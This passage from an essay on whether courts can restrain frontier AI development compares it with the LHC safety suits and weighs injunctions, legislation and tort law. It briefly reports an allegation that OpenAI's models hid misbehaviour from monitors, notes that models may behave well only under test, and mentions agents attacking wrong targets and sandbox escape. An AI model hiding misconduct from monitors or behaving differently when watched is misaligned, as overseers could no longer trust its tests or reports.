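Collisions like the collider's already happen in nature, and Discover's *Talking About LHC Safety* pointed out that astronomers can still see the dense stars that have undergone them. Nature offers no similar evidence about AI models. A developer can point to earlier models that caused no catastrophe, but the next one may have abilities that they lacked. Test results are also weaker evidence than the stars' survival, because a model that behaves well during a test may not do so afterwards. California alleges, for example, that OpenAI's models concealed their misbehaviour from monitors.

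Without this evidence, the company cannot show that catastrophe is practically impossible, but residents cannot use that failure as proof that the model is dangerous. Under the German test, the lack of evidence helps residents who have already substantiated their claim. It helps the company in an American court, where plaintiffs must show a substantial risk from the start.

The judge would also have to decide when the danger begins. CERN had announced a date for its first beam, and collisions could occur only while the machine was running. An AI company trains a model over weeks or months, uses it internally, and may release it much later. The agents in the July attack ran on experimental models, so an order that only delayed public release would not have prevented it. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), other people can copy them, and no later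 order can recall every copy.

A suit filed before training begins may look speculative, but by the time the court rules, the company may have replaced the model with a better one. The residents should ask for an order based on what a model can do, such as whether it can break out of a standard sandbox, because a company could avoid an order against a named model by renaming it. They would also have to convince the judge that a halt would do more good than harm. Johnson argued that the public gains very little from collider experiments compared with what physicists gain, but many people use AI at work and at home, so the public would lose more if the court stopped a model.

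### Leaving AI to legislatures

Some judges have already suggested that these cases do not belong in court. When Chhabria dismissed one in 2024, he reminded the plaintiffs that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". In Hunt's case, OpenAI argued that AI safety was a political question, which federal courts have no power to decide. Otake did not rule on that argument.

A legislature can set one standard for every developer in its territory, which removes much of the problem of rivals. It can weigh the benefits of AI against the danger without waiting for a plaintiff with the right kind of injury, and it can create an agency with technical staff to update the rules. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) shows how slow courts are by comparison. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023, and by May 2026 the case had more than 1,300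 docket entries and did not appear close to resolution. While the case was pending, Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled in the second half of 2025 and then doubled again in three months.

Delay also affects the result. Wilf-Townsend calculates that the capital spending four large technology companies planned for 2026 would rank as the world's 25th largest economy, just above Argentina's. He doubts that many judges would adopt a debatable reading of the law that endangered so much investment. A judge asked to stop a frontier model would face the same pressure, which grows as the case continues. Governments can act faster than courts. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

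But legislators may not pass the laws. Hunt turned to the court after failing to get safety legislation introduced in Hawaii, and Wilf-Townsend himself thinks Congress is unresponsive. Johnson argued that politics handles unlikely catastrophes badly because voters underestimate dangers they cannot easily imagine.

Congress could help plaintiffs by giving citizens a right to sue over AI safety, which would also make redressability easier to show. That solution is now less certain. Fortune (2026) reported in August that conservative legal activists and Elon Musk's AI company, with support from the Trump administration, were challenging citizen suits as unconstitutional. The challengers argue that only the president and federal agencies may decide how to enforce federal law.

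The argument for legislation is convincing as advice to lawmakers, but it is less useful to a judge deciding a case already filed, because negligence, nuisance and consumer law still apply until a legislature replaces them. If the judge sends the plaintiffs to Congress, the company can continue in the meantime.

### Reviewing the developers' assessments

Johnson argues that judges should not refuse a case because it is difficult. They decided disputes about careless driving and dangerous floors for centuries without calculating probabilities. He accepts that a court could ignore a tiny, uncertain risk to one person, but not a similar risk to millions. He also rejects the political-question argument, partly because private organisations can run dangerous experiments without government involvement.

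His method suits AI companies better than CERN in some ways. AI companies compete for customers and investors, so they have stronger reasons to cut corners than a publicly funded laboratory. They keep more of their work secret, and discovery could give a judge internal test results that regulators and the public have never seen. As with the collider, a judge who distrusted the assessment could order a temporary halt while outsiders made a new one.

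The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan takes a similar view of who should assess the risks, though he favors regulation. The ALI Adviser quotes his conclusion that government institutions or "credibly neutral third-party experts" urgently need the power to investigate and reduce the risks of frontier AI. A permanent body could build on what it learned from earlier models, while a judge would have to start again in each case.

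A more basic weakness is that probably no frontier developer today would do well if judged on the strength of its theory or on its independence, so a strict judge could stop careful and careless developers alike. Johnson also assumes that somebody can afford to sue. He notes that a private plaintiff would spend far more on the case than her own share of the danger justifies, and the legal scholar Barry Furrow has proposed public funding for lawyers in such cases.

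### Relying on ordinary duties

Plaintiffs can avoid many of these problems by suing over duties that companies already have. California needs to prove only that OpenAI was careless or misleading, not that AI might kill everyone. The state attorneys general who wrote to the company in August similarly said that its failure to ensure safety posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm" to their states, in the Iowa Attorney General's words. A state that enforces its own law in its own courts does not have to meet the federal standing test. The judge can also order specific measures, such as better sandboxes and continuous monitoring.

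In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects tort law, which covers negligence and nuisance, to be the main control on frontier AI until stronger regulation arrives. Companies may argue that they could not have foreseen exactly how an agent would cause harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* rejects that defence when only the particular path to the harm was new or obscure. Before the July attack, OpenAI may not have predicted a message board or a break-in at Hugging Face, but a company that tells its models to hack should expect some of them to attack the wrong target.

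Some lawyers would apply a stricter standard than negligence. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous, like blasting with explosives, so that developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The article concedes that courts have usually limited this rule to physical injuries and property damage, while many AI incidents so far have involved data.

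Ordinary legal duties cover the extreme danger only indirectly. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful, but that cannot deter it from a disaster that would leave nobody alive to sue. Consumer law applies to false reassurances, so a company that openly warned the public its model might cause extinction would not be deceiving anyone. Territory is also a problem, because the Florida Attorney General's complaint seeks to end OpenAI's practices in Florida, and the company could comply while training the same model in Texas.

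Ramakrishnan thinks tort liability may do harm. Society relies on AI developers to discover and understand the risks, and a company that can be sued for ignoring a known danger has a reason not to look for one. He therefore treats tort law as a temporary measure.

Suits over ordinary duties are the most likely to produce useful court orders soon. Judges know how to decide whether a company was careless or dishonest, and better containment would reduce the risk of a catastrophe even if nobody proved in court that one was likely. Johnson's factors could help in such a case, because a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care will need to know how far to trust its safety tests. But such suits are a poor basis for stopping all frontier development. A government that wanted to do that would need legislation and probably agreements with other countries.

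### The collider scare as an argument against AI fears

The collider has run for years without destroying anything, so it is a convenient example for anyone who thinks fears about AI are groundless. A physicist writing for Project Syndicate compared people who feared black holes to false prophets and complained that "doom sells". One could argue that fears about AI follow the same pattern, in which frightened people use technical language to predict the end of the world, the press spreads their fears, and nothing happens.

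This argument has some merit. The collider critics were sincere, and some had scientific training, but they were almost certainly wrong. Their record is a good reason for courts to require a coherent causal account before taking a warning seriously. It also shows why it is a weak reply to say that nobody can be perfectly sure. The article in *Discover* expected that reply from some readers, however well physicists explained the evidence. People who fear AI sometimes argue the same way, and a judge should give the reply no more weight when it comes from them.

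The comparison with the collider does not prove that AI is safe. The collider was harmless because of facts about gravity, cosmic rays and dense stars, none of which affect whether engineers can control a computer program. Its safe operation is also not strong evidence against critics who thought the risk was small, since a critic who put it at one in a thousand would have expected the machine to run safely with a probability of 99.9 per cent.

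CERN's physicists said there was no danger and gave a detailed argument that others could check, whereas senior people at AI companies say there is a danger, and some admit that they do not yet know how to remove it. They may be exaggerating, but a court cannot reject their warnings by citing expert consensus, as the German judges rejected Schröter's.
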